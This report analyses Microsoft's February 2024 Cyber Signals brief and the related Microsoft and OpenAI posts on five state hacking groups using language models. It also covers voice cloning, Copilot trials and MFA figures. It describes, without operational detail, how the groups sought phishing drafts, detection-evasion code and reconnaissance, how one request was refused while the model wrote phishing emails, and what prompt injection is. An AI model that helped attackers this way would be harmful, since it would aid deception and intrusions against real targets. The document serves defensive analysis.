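# Microsoft's Cyber Signals Issue 6 (February 2024): State Hackers' Use of Language Models, AI Fraud and Voice Cloning

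## What did Microsoft and OpenAI publish on February 14, 2024, and how did they find the hackers?

*Cyber Signals* is Microsoft's series of short reports on current computer security threats, written mainly for security managers in companies and public bodies. The sixth issue, Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), appeared on February 14, 2024. On the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each published a web post about the finding that made the news. Five hacking groups with ties to the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had been using OpenAI's large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write prose or computer code. The hackers had used the models for background research, translation, help with code and drafting deceptive emails. OpenAI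 closed their accounts, and the companies reported finding no significant attack that relied on the models.

Specialists had expected hackers to use AI tools. Western security officials had warned since 2023 that this was happening but had offered few specifics, as Reuters noted in a report that Insurance Journal (2024) carried. What was new was that an AI company named the groups. Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, told Reuters that this was "one of the first, if not the first" public accounts of its kind from an AI company. The announcement also came in a year when more than 50 countries were to hold elections. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use ...*, recalled that Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, had told Congress the previous April that China and AI were the two "epoch-defining" threats.

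China's embassy in Washington rejected the report as "groundless smears". Some security professionals criticized Microsoft's own role. Gary McGraw, a veteran of the field, asked why the company was selling defensive tools for a problem it was helping to create instead of making the models more secure. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* noted in its second paragraph that Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main investors, so both companies had a stake in the product whose misuse they were reporting.

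### The brief and the two posts

The brief covers the most topics of the three documents but contains the least information about the hackers. About one of its eight pages is on the five groups. The rest covers AI fraud, voice cloning (using a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them), Microsoft's own use of AI in defence, advice to organisations and a profile of a Microsoft data scientist. In the PDF edition, Microsoft described whom the Russian group attacks but not what the group had asked the models.

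That detail is in the Microsoft post, a long article on the company's security blog titled "Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI". In it, Microsoft gave each group a section, sorted the group's activity under labels such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", and explained how it had learned of the activity. Microsoft was also working with MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps public catalogues of attackers' methods, to add these labels to the catalogues so that other firms could track the same behaviour under the same names.

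OpenAI's statement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), is much shorter, with one sentence on each group's activity and a link to the Microsoft post for technical details. It matters because OpenAI ran the service and confirmed that the accounts existed and that it had terminated them.

All three documents use Microsoft's names for the groups. Security firms use the term "threat actor" for a person or group that carries out or prepares cyberattacks, and each firm gives its own code names to the actors it tracks. Microsoft's names are based on weather, and the second word stands for a country: Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China. The first word only distinguishes groups from the same country, such as the two Typhoons on the list. Microsoft had earlier named groups after chemical elements, and other firms'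 names are still widely used. Bajak, for instance, refers to Forest Blizzard as Fancy Bear.

| Microsoft's name | Affiliation, according to Microsoft | Microsoft's older name | Names at other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia: military intelligence (GRU), Unit 26165 | Strontium | APT28, Fancy Bear |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Thallium | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran: probable connection to the Revolutionary Guard | Curium | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc |
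| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Chromium | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, Bronze University |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Sodium | APT4, Maverick Panda |

The names in the last column are approximate matches. Microsoft wrote that its groups "overlap" with those of other researchers, who define their groups from their own evidence.

### From known infrastructure to closed accounts

Microsoft started from hackers it already knew. Its threat intelligence team was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware gangs (criminals who lock up a victim's files and demand payment). Such groups use invented identities and work from infrastructure such as servers, domains and internet addresses. Microsoft's analysts and automated systems continually compare these traces to link particular infrastructure to a particular group. The company described its findings about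 LLMs as activity "collected from known threat actor infrastructure". So it had already attributed certain infrastructure to, say, Forest Blizzard, and then noticed someone using an AI service from it.

Microsoft passed this information to OpenAI, which examined its own platform and terminated the accounts it identified as belonging to the five groups. OpenAI did not describe this examination, but it said that its investigators generally use its own models, among other means, to follow up leads, analyse how an adversary is interacting with the service and assess what the adversary is after. Microsoft ended its entry on each group by stating that the group's accounts and assets had been disabled.

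This method can only find groups that Microsoft already tracks, and only when they use infrastructure that it has already tied to them. A careful hacker who opened a ChatGPT account on a new laptop, over a connection with no history, would probably not have been found this way. Microsoft also called the five groups a "sample" of the activity it had observed, chosen because they best illustrated the techniques that the industry would need to track, so five is not a full count of the state groups that were using LLMs. OpenAI mentioned only five actors.

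The companies withheld many details. Neither Rotsted nor Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, would tell Reuters how many accounts OpenAI had suspended or how heavily the groups had used them. The posts paraphrase the hackers' requests but quote none of their prompts, and they give almost no dates. Microsoft wrote that Salmon Typhoon used LLMs "throughout 2023" but gave no period for the other four groups. Several groups had asked for help with social engineering (deceiving a person into giving access, money or information), particularly spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for one chosen target or a small group. The companies named no victims and did not report whether anyone had sent the messages. Microsoft also did not say whether it had seen connections to OpenAI's service, account details or the text itself on the hackers' infrastructure.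 Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a precise account of the detection would teach the hackers how to avoid it. But without more detail, outside researchers cannot check the attributions or estimate the scale.

### What the companies promised to do next time

Along with the findings, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with hackers who use AI. They apply to state hacking groups (which the industry calls "advanced persistent threats"), groups that run long campaigns to sway opinion ("advanced persistent manipulators"), and the criminal syndicates Microsoft tracks. The principles appear in full in the Microsoft post and in a single sentence in the brief.

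Microsoft promised to act against any such group it found using its AI services, by disabling accounts, ending services or limiting access. If it saw the group using another company's AI, it would promptly notify that company and share the relevant data, so that the company could verify the finding and act under its own policies. It would also regularly exchange information with others in the field about how hackers were using AI and, "as appropriate", tell the public what it had found and done.

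The promise to act is stricter than it looks because it depends on who the user is. Burt told Reuters that the ban applied whether or not a group had broken the law or the terms of service: "we don't want them to have access to this technology". Forest Blizzard could therefore lose its account even for asking a harmless question about radar. Yet the ban did not extend to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Burt defended singling out AI by saying the technology was new and very powerful. That distinction is a little odd here, since Microsoft itself compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to the use of a search engine.

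The duty to notify describes what Microsoft had just done with OpenAI, and Microsoft did it again within a year. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) cited unnamed people who said that Microsoft's security researchers noticed someone drawing large amounts of data out of OpenAI's models in the autumn of 2024, through the paid interface for software developers. According to these people, the researchers suspected people with links to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. The principles don't strictly cover this case, because the suspected activity was unauthorised copying from a commercial product, but the steps were the same.

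OpenAI committed to monitoring and disrupting state-affiliated actors, exchanging information with the industry, using what it learned from misuse to improve its safeguards, and reporting to the public "when warranted". Microsoft's commitments were similar, but they also covered ordinary criminals and did not include learning from misuse. Both companies kept the right to decide what to tell the public, Microsoft with the phrase "as appropriate" and OpenAI with "when warranted". OpenAI also conceded that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse.

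### Did the companies spy on their users?

Six days after the announcement, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024) that Microsoft or OpenAI could only know how the hackers used their models if they were to "spy on chatbot sessions". He supposed that the terms of service allowed this, and he thought the announcement confirmed what people had assumed.

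Schneier was quoting from the web edition of Microsoft's brief, which does not explain how the hackers were detected. The Microsoft post does, and its explanation refutes part of his argument. Microsoft did not need to read anyone's chats to identify the suspects, because it had found them through infrastructure it was already watching. One commenter under Schneier's post guessed something similar, that the companies might have detected the hackers by other means and only then noticed that they were using chatbots.

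But this detection method does not explain how the companies knew what the hackers had typed. Microsoft reported that Crimson Sandstorm had used a model to write a phishing email that would lure prominent feminists to a fake website. An internet address would not reveal that, so a person or program must have read the text. Microsoft may have recovered part of it from the hackers' own infrastructure, as its wording does not rule this out, but OpenAI's records are the more likely source. OpenAI has since been more open about reading what users type. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists scammers' inputs as a primary source of evidence and reproduces a letter that one scammer had shared with ChatGPT.

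So Schneier was right that somebody reads chats, but wrong that this was the only way to catch these users. The effect on privacy depends mainly on how many other people's chats OpenAI looked at during the investigation. The intrusion was narrow if its investigators opened only the accounts Microsoft's leads pointed to, but very wide if they searched every user's sessions for similar behaviour. Neither company addressed this in February 2024.

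Several of Schneier's readers thought "spying" was the wrong word. One compared the practice to an email provider scanning messages for spam. Another said AI companies run automatic classifiers on every query to look for signs of crime or self-harm, and log the results so that an unusual cluster can prompt a closer look. A third had read the terms of service some months earlier and said they let the provider keep records for 30 days.

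Schneier and Barath Raghavan took up this reply in June 2024 in an essay for IEEE Spectrum, which Schneier also posted on his blog, Schneier on Security, as *Online Privacy and Overfishing*. As they put the reply, everyone knows that cloud providers monitor their users, and it is unfair to call something spying when people expect it. Their answer comes from fisheries science. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. Each generation therefore measured only the latest, modest-looking decline and missed the devastating cumulative one. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". Schneier and Raghavan think the same thing has happened to privacy. People now expect monitoring because companies have spent years accustoming them to it, so their expectation cannot justify it. They add that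 US constitutional law has the same weakness, because the Supreme Court ties the right to privacy to what a person can reasonably expect. They want regulators to work out what a healthy level of privacy would be and set limits accordingly, as fisheries managers now do with catches.

This is a good answer to the argument from expectation, but it is less useful for the case that prompted it. Schneier and Raghavan treat a provider's search for hackers and its collection of data for advertising as parts of one trend, and they do not propose a rule for what OpenAI may read when Microsoft gives it a lead on Russian military intelligence. The comparison with spam filtering is somewhat persuasive here because it depends on the purpose of the monitoring, so it would hold even if nobody expected to be monitored.

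### The reports that followed

OpenAI has kept its promise to go on reporting. In its February 2026 report, it wrote of the two years since it "began publishing these threat reports", so the February 2024 post was the first in a series. The later reports are fuller. One from June 2025 covered ten cases, four of them of likely Chinese origin, and included social engineering, covert influence campaigns, cyber threats and fake employment schemes. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called it "a brief window" into how malicious actors use AI, brief because the models had not been good enough for such work a year earlier. That October, OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. This approach is sensible, but it bears on the privacy question because finding a pattern requires looking across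 many sessions.

The evidence has improved as well. OpenAI's February 2026 report included redacted images of the scammers' material and an estimate that one operation was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. OpenAI warned that this figure came from the scammers and that it could not verify the number. The 2024 post had nothing comparable. In March 2026, Microsoft added a note to the top of its own post directing readers to newer research.

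Over 2026 OpenAI turned to reports on one or two campaigns at a time, most of them about propaganda. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts of likely Chinese origin that had generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of Russian accounts promoting a self-described expert community in Israel. On October 8, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America and a set of invented journalists from Iran. Antoniuk (2026) summarized that report the next day in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The report's opening sentence links to earlier OpenAI reports, starting with the post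 of February 14, 2024.

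## What were the five state groups doing with language models?

Most of the groups' requests were for things an analyst or a junior programmer might ask for, such as background on a subject, a short script, a translation or a draft email. Most of the groups used the models for work they already did by other means. The requests mattered because of who made them and what the groups probably meant to do with the answers. Microsoft and OpenAI described each group separately.

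### Forest Blizzard

Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group usually called APT28 or Fancy Bear, is the best known of the five. *APT28* (2017), its page in the catalogue kept by the non-profit MITRE, lists 15 names for the group and traces its activity back to at least 2004. The group reportedly broke into Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and the Democratic National Committee in 2016. In 2018 the US indicted five officers of its unit for operations against the World Anti-Doping Agency, the international chemical weapons watchdog and others. The group targets governments, NGOs, and organisations in defence, energy, transport and technology, and has been extremely active against organisations in or connected with Ukraine during the war.

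The group used OpenAI's models mainly to study satellites and radar. Microsoft reported that the group asked about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and particular technical parameters, and thought the questions might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. They look more like questions from a military intelligence officer than from a hacker, and neither company connected them to a particular break-in. The group also asked for help with basic scripting, which means writing short programs that automate routine jobs such as sorting files or selecting data.

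### Emerald Sleet

Emerald Sleet, which other researchers call Kimsuky, spies on people who study North Korea. According to a government advisory on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the group works under the RGB, North Korea's military intelligence agency, and its main mission is to supply the regime with stolen data and geopolitical insight. MITRE's *Kimsuky* (2019) dates the group to at least 2012. The group first targeted South Korean government bodies, think tanks and individual experts, and later added the United Nations and targets in the United States, Japan, Russia and Europe.

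Microsoft had found the group posing as universities and NGOs to get experts to reply with their views on policy towards North Korea. Such emails need not carry malicious software, because the replies themselves provide the intelligence. According to the advisory, some targets underestimate the danger because they don't regard their research as sensitive.

The group used language models to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts concerned with defence or with North Korea's nuclear weapons. It also used them to draft text that Microsoft thought was likely meant for spear phishing against such people. OpenAI described the search slightly more broadly, saying it covered defence issues in the Asia-Pacific region.

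The group's other requests were technical. It wanted help with basic scripts and web technologies, and it read about publicly known security flaws, including Follina, which was catalogued in 2022 and affects a Microsoft diagnostic tool. Known flaws are still useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to install fixes.

### Crimson Sandstorm

Crimson Sandstorm, the group with probable ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, has targeted defence, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology organisations since at least 2017. It typically deceives people directly or compromises websites they are likely to visit to deliver malware it has written with .NET, Microsoft's software development platform.

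Its use of the models followed the same pattern. The group generated several phishing emails, including the one aimed at prominent feminists and another pretending to come from an international development agency. It also asked for help with .NET, code for apps and websites, and avoiding detection on a computer it had already broken into.

OpenAI and Microsoft describe that last request differently. OpenAI wrote that the group was "researching common ways malware could evade detection", which sounds like background reading. Microsoft wrote that the group was attempting to get help developing code to evade detection. The difference matters because an explanation of a well-known method adds little to what a search engine provides, whereas working code would save the attackers labour. Microsoft's word "attempting" leaves it unclear whether the model supplied any code.

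### Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon

Microsoft described both Chinese groups as state-affiliated but did not name an agency behind either. Charcoal Typhoon has the wider range of targets: governments, universities, communications infrastructure, oil and gas companies and technology firms, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It is also interested in people worldwide who oppose China's policies.

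The group used the models to research companies, security tools and vulnerabilities, to write and debug scripts, and to translate and compose messages that were probably meant to win targets' trust. The most worrying use was what Microsoft called "LLM-refined operational command techniques". The group had asked about advanced commands and about gaining deeper access to and control of a system, which an intruder typically wants after getting in. This use appears only in Microsoft's post. OpenAI omitted it from its sentence on the group, and Microsoft mentioned only preliminary research in the brief. Microsoft did not claim in the post that the group had used the answers against a real victim, and it described the activity overall as a "limited exploration".

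Salmon Typhoon has operated for more than a decade, with some quiet periods. Its past targets include US defence contractors, government agencies and organisations working on cryptographic technology. It asked the models about intelligence agencies, notable individuals, regional geopolitics, US influence, internal affairs and other hacking groups. Microsoft thought the group was testing how well the models worked as a source on sensitive subjects. Salmon Typhoon also used the models to translate technical papers and find errors in code, and asked about common ways to conceal activity on a computer.

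Salmon Typhoon also asked for help developing code that Microsoft thought might be malicious, and the model refused. This is the only refusal either company reported, and OpenAI did not mention it, although the model was its own. Microsoft did not specify what the group asked for, how often it asked, or whether it tried rewording the request, so the episode does not show how reliably the model refused such requests.

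Crimson Sandstorm's phishing emails suggest that this protection was limited. The model wrote them, perhaps because an email from a development agency looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know who is sending it. Most of the requests in the five profiles looked harmless too, so their content alone gave little reason to refuse them. Closing the accounts avoided this problem because that decision was based on who the user was.

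### Observed and anticipated misuse

Microsoft labeled all this activity by technique. It used seven labels in the profiles, but these do not match the nine in the post's appendix, which Microsoft called a full list.

| Technique label | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | In the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
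| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLM-supported social engineering | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| LLM-refined operational command techniques | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| LLM-aided technical translation and explanation | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
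| LLM-aided development | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| LLM-advised resource development | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Scripting is the only label that Microsoft gave to all five groups. Reconnaissance applies to four and social engineering to three. OpenAI's shorter account also mentions help with code or scripts for every group. The table shows how each group used the models but not how much, so a group that asked for one script gets the same "Yes" as a group that asked for a hundred.

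The labels are also quite loose. In the appendix, Microsoft defines LLM-informed reconnaissance as gathering "actionable intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities". This definition fits Forest Blizzard's interest in radar, but not Emerald Sleet's search for experts or Salmon Typhoon's questions about notable people, which Microsoft gave the same label.

Two labels from the profiles are missing from the appendix: operational command techniques, which Microsoft applied to both Chinese groups, and technical translation. Microsoft gave no reason, and the omission looks like an editing mistake. More importantly, four labels in the appendix belong to no group. They cover using a model to develop software, including malware; to create or refine the harmful code that an attack delivers; to get around protections such as two-factor authentication; and to plan operations and build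 or modify tools. Microsoft wrote that the appendix drew on its analysis of the groups "as well as other potential misuse of AI". So at least some of the list is a forecast, and citing all nine labels as things state hackers were doing in 2023 overstates the evidence.

However, Salmon Typhoon's rejected request for code would fit under one of the four, LLM-aided development, as would Charcoal Typhoon's use of the models to support tool development. Microsoft filed the rejected request under scripting and gave the tool development no separate label, so the line between observed and anticipated misuse depends partly on how Microsoft sorted the cases. By contrast, nothing in the profiles resembles an attempt to get around two-factor authentication.

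The introduction to the post has a similar problem. Microsoft wrote there that its research dealt with prompt injection and fraud by known threat actors, as well as attempted misuse of LLMs. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will process, so that it follows the attacker's wishes instead of its user's. The summary that accompanies Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* is firmer and presents all three as "observed activity". But none of the five profiles describes a prompt injection or a case of fraud, so the introduction isn't evidence that these groups did either. Both subjects come up in the brief, so Microsoft may have been introducing everything it published that day.

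### What happened to the labels at MITRE

Microsoft had proposed two MITRE catalogues for the labels. ATT&CK records how attackers behave in general, while ATLAS covers AI systems as targets. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that ordinary security models do not fully capture the new ways of attacking such systems. Microsoft had already worked with MITRE to expand ATLAS. But ATT&CK was the more natural place for the labels, because the five groups were using ChatGPT to help them attack other people, not attacking ChatGPT itself.

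MITRE released version 15 of ATT&CK on April 23, 2024, less than ten weeks after the announcement. MITRE's *Updates* (2024) credits a member of Microsoft's threat intelligence team among the contributors. The release included a new entry, "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence", which cites both companies' posts. It is a single broad entry, whereas Microsoft had listed nine labels. Under MITRE's definition, attackers may obtain generative AI tools and use them for reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering and even creating payloads.

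Merging the labels was reasonable because ATT&CK already had entries for phishing and for developing malicious software, and a phishing email is the same technique whether a person or a model wrote it. The new behavior was attackers acquiring an AI tool, and MITRE gave that its own entry.

The individual groups' activity was harder to classify. MITRE's *APT28 (G0007)*, a data file of the Russian group's techniques, lists the satellite research under "Gather Victim Org Information", although neither company had named a victim organisation. It lists the group's scripting help under "Search Open Technical Databases", an odd label for asking a chatbot for code. MITRE's *Kimsuky (G0094)* uses the same heading for Emerald Sleet's reading about known flaws. The introduction to a newer MITRE profile of Kimsuky, which the security company Glexia reproduces, is closer to Microsoft's account. It mentions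 all four categories that Microsoft had assigned to the group, which are vulnerability research, scripting, social engineering and reconnaissance.

MITRE took another two years to add a closer match for LLM-informed reconnaissance. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) covers using public AI services to find targets, study organisations and look up contact details. One of the entry's two examples is Emerald Sleet's search for think tanks and experts. MITRE wrote the entry in March 2026 and released it with version 19 of ATT&CK, which the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to April 28. A companion entry, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, covers text, audio, images and video that attackers prepare, with or without AI, to deceive people. The October edition of *Updates* (2026) announced further "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a record of an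 AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

Microsoft had hoped that a shared vocabulary would help the industry create countermeasures, but the catalogue offers defenders little help against reconnaissance. MITRE warns that they cannot easily prevent attackers from querying an AI service, because much of the activity happens where the target organisation cannot see it. For example, a think tank that receives a well-written email cannot see the chatbot session behind it. MITRE advises defenders to look for later stages of the attack instead.

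The companies that run the models are in a better position, and at least one has used ATT&CK roughly as Microsoft intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and mapped their behaviour onto the catalogue's techniques. It chose these accounts because it had enough detail about each to do the mapping.

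## What did the brief claim about fraud, voice cloning and AI as a defence, and what supported it?

In the rest of the brief, Microsoft warned ordinary businesses that AI was making fraud easier and argued that AI could "tip the scales for defenders". It cited little evidence for the warnings and somewhat more for the defences, several of which it sells.

### A voice from three seconds of speech

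On fraud, Microsoft claimed that "a three-second voice sample can train a model to sound like anyone" and that a voicemail greeting would be enough. It gave no source.

The most likely source of the brief's three-second figure is Microsoft's own research. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) described VALL-E, a system that can read any text aloud in a new speaker's voice after a three-second recording. The company and the recording length both match, but nothing in the brief confirms the link.

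If VALL-E is the source, "train" is the wrong word. VALL-E was trained beforehand on about 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings by some 7,000 speakers. The three-second sample is a prompt, like the text a person types into ChatGPT, and it does not change the model.

VALL-E treats speech much as an LLM treats text. EnCodec, an existing audio compressor, divides a recording into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. Three seconds of speech therefore become 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 codes, or a little over two kilobytes. The first code in each frame captures broad properties, including who is speaking, and the other seven add finer detail.

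To clone a voice, the user supplies a sample, its transcript and the new sentence. The system converts both texts into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. One model then takes the first code from each frame of the sample and continues the sequence frame by frame, tending to keep the same voice. A second model fills in the remaining seven codes for each frame, and EnCodec turns the codes back into sound. When the researchers withheld the sample from the first model, a software score for similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

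Cloning is easier than the brief implied, because an attacker with a finished model does not need to train it for each new victim. But "anyone" was an exaggeration. Wang and colleagues asked six native English speakers to rate how closely the clones resembled the real speakers, on a scale from 1 to 5. The clones scored 4.38 for audiobook voices, against 4.5 for genuine recordings, and 3.81 against 4.29 for a second set of speakers with more varied accents. The researchers conceded that their training data "still cannot cover everyone's voice" and that the system sometimes slurred, dropped or repeated words. Microsoft notes on the project's website, *VALL-E Family*, that the likeness also depends on the sample's length and quality and on background noise. A voicemail greeting may well be longer than three seconds, but its sound is usually worse than an audiobook's.

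Voice cloning soon became as capable as the brief had claimed. Four months after the brief, Microsoft researchers published *VALL-E 2* (2024), which presented the first system to reach "human parity" at cloning an unfamiliar voice from a short sample.

### Why a copied voice is dangerous

Microsoft's broader concern was identity proofing, or checking that people are who they claim to be. It pointed out that much of business and private life relies on informal checks, such as recognising someone's voice, face, email address or writing style. These checks worked because the features were hard to imitate, even though they weren't secret. People can replace a stolen password but not their voice, and they give away samples of it whenever they speak on the phone. Wang and colleagues had warned that VALL-E might be used to impersonate a particular speaker or to fool software that identifies people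 by voice.

On the same page of the PDF edition, Microsoft linked to its announcement, from eight days earlier, of Face Check, its face-verification product. But faces can be faked too. *The state of cyber defense*, Microsoft's summary of its 2025 threat report, said that the use of AI forgeries had grown 195% worldwide, and that the techniques could now defeat selfie checks and "liveness" tests, which look for natural blinking or head movements. It did not say whether they could defeat Face Check.

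In its next annual report, Microsoft (2026) described a shift "from implicit trust to explicit verification". For example, an employee who gets an urgent payment request from a voice that sounds like an executive's would call the executive back on a known number before sending the money.

### What Microsoft had seen and what it expected

The brief mentioned two fraud-related developments that Microsoft had actually observed. One was an "influx of perfectly written emails", without the language errors that often give phishing away. Microsoft gave no count or period, and did not explain how it could tell an AI-written email from one by a fluent human. The claim is plausible, since some of the state groups had drafted phishing emails with OpenAI's models, but the scale of the influx is unknown. Microsoft was improving its filters to look at signals other than the writing, which made sense whether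 or not AI had written the emails.

Later figures measure how well such emails work, not how common they are. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, Microsoft's 2025 report gave a click-through rate of 54% for AI-written phishing emails and 12% for conventional ones. The first rate is 4.5 times the second, but Microsoft wrote in its summary of the report that AI-driven phishing was "three times more effective".

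The other development involved a Brazilian company that Microsoft had stopped doing business with. The company tried to return under a new identity, repeatedly disguising its details and concealing who owned it. Microsoft's AI systems used nearly a dozen risk signals to link the new applicant to the old company and block it. The story appears under the warning about "AI-powered fraud", but Microsoft did not report that the company had used AI. It is an example of AI detecting fraud, with rather little detail and no company name, date or sum of money.

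The brief presents deepfakes and voice cloning as a forecast. Microsoft "anticipates" that AI will make social engineering more sophisticated, particularly if attackers find AI tools without built-in safeguards. The brief describes no fraud involving a cloned voice and gives no figure for losses.

In March 2026, two years later, Microsoft listed voice cloning among the behaviours it had observed, with criminals impersonating executives or other trusted people in phone calls and in business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The forecast was right about the kind of attack, but Microsoft again described no particular case and gave no losses. Its one detailed example involving voices was Jasper Sleet, its name for a group of North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities. They used voice-changing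 software in interviews to mask their accents, rather than to copy a particular person's voice.

Fraud by phone has grown. Paubox's *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline* (2026) summarises Microsoft's figures for malicious calls through Teams, its meeting and messaging service. By June 2026, attempts had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, while monthly phishing emails fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June. This fits the forecast but does not confirm it, because the totals don't separate cloned voices from ordinary ones, and human scammers can make such calls without AI. Measuring how much cloning contributed would require a count of cases in which investigators had established that the voice was synthetic, and the amount of money lost in them.

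### The trial of Copilot for Security

The brief gives some very large figures on defence, such as 65 trillion security signals a day, but these measure how much data Microsoft handles, not how many attacks it stops. The best evidence for AI as a defence is a randomised trial of Copilot for Security, an AI assistant that helps security analysts investigate attacks. Microsoft reported that people using it were 44% more accurate and 26% faster, "regardless of their expertise level".

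The brief's footnote contradicts that last phrase, describing the 149 participants as "security novices" with basic IT skills. Microsoft (2023) had correctly described the two figures as results for analysts who were "new in career" when it first published them the previous November.

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in full, as well as a second trial with 147 professionals. Participants, a random half of whom had Copilot, investigated two simulated attacks, one involving ransomware and the other email fraud. They answered multiple-choice questions in three tasks, on the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and also wrote a summary.

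| Result | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 15 without Copilot | 7.15 | 9.07 |
| Average score out of 15 with Copilot | 9.67 | 9.74 |
| Gain in accuracy | 35% | 7% |
| Estimated time saved overall | 26% | 23% |
| Estimated time saved on the response task | 19% (not statistically significant) | None: 26% slower |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15, without Copilot | 5.89 | 4.67 |
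| Key facts in the summary, out of 15, with Copilot | 10.61 | 6.95 |

The novices' gain in accuracy is 35%, not 44%, because the researchers had changed their data cleaning since November. Their paper is dated January 2024, the month before the brief. The web edition of the brief uses the product's later name, Security Copilot, but still gives 44%.

Professionals' accuracy improved much less, and nearly all of the improvement came from analysing scripts. They were also slower with Copilot on the response task. Edelman and colleagues thought this was because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

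Novices with Copilot scored higher than professionals without it. This result is impressive, but it may reflect the design of the test as much as the quality of the tool. The researchers acknowledged that their tasks were closely linked to what Copilot can do, whereas in real work an analyst must first decide what to investigate. They had also taken away the professionals' usual tools.

The speed figures compare Copilot users' times with an estimate of how long participants without it would have needed to reach the same accuracy. In measured time, novices without Copilot took only about five minutes longer, at least partly because many gave up. Novices with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes.

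The summaries are the weakest part of the evidence. Participants could paste in Copilot's text, and the researchers used a language model to count how many of 15 key facts each summary contained. They did not use it to check for unsupported claims, so an invented detail would not have lowered a summary's content score.

On March 13, 2024, Microsoft announced the professionals' results and Copilot's April 1 sale date in the same post. A Microsoft marketing sheet, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, called the results "astounding" and left out the task on which Copilot users were slower.

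*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared changes in real workplaces that had adopted Copilot with changes in a control group over the same period. Three months after adoption, the adopters' time to resolve security incidents had fallen by about 30% relative to the control group. But the organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot, and the researchers, all from Microsoft, cautioned that other differences between the groups might explain the result. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that Copilot saves analysts time. They do not show whether it helps defenders more than similar tools help attackers, which it would have to do to "tip the scales".

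### Where the 99 percent figure comes from

Microsoft also advised organisations to enable multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and another proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. According to the brief, this "reduces the risk of account takeover by over 99 percent".

Microsoft had been making similar claims for years. Its *One simple action you can take* (2019) put the figure at 99.9% of attacks. The version in the brief probably comes from Meyer, Burt and colleagues' *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), a Microsoft study whose second author, Tom Burt, also spoke to Reuters about the state hackers. Middle East Insurance Review's *Multi-factor authentication can cut 99% of cyber attacks* (2023) reported the 99.2% figure from Microsoft's 2023 Digital Defense Report, which the brief lists among its sources.

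Meyer and colleagues studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of sessions and counted the accounts that attackers had taken over. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate the total. They concluded attackers had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it. The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%.

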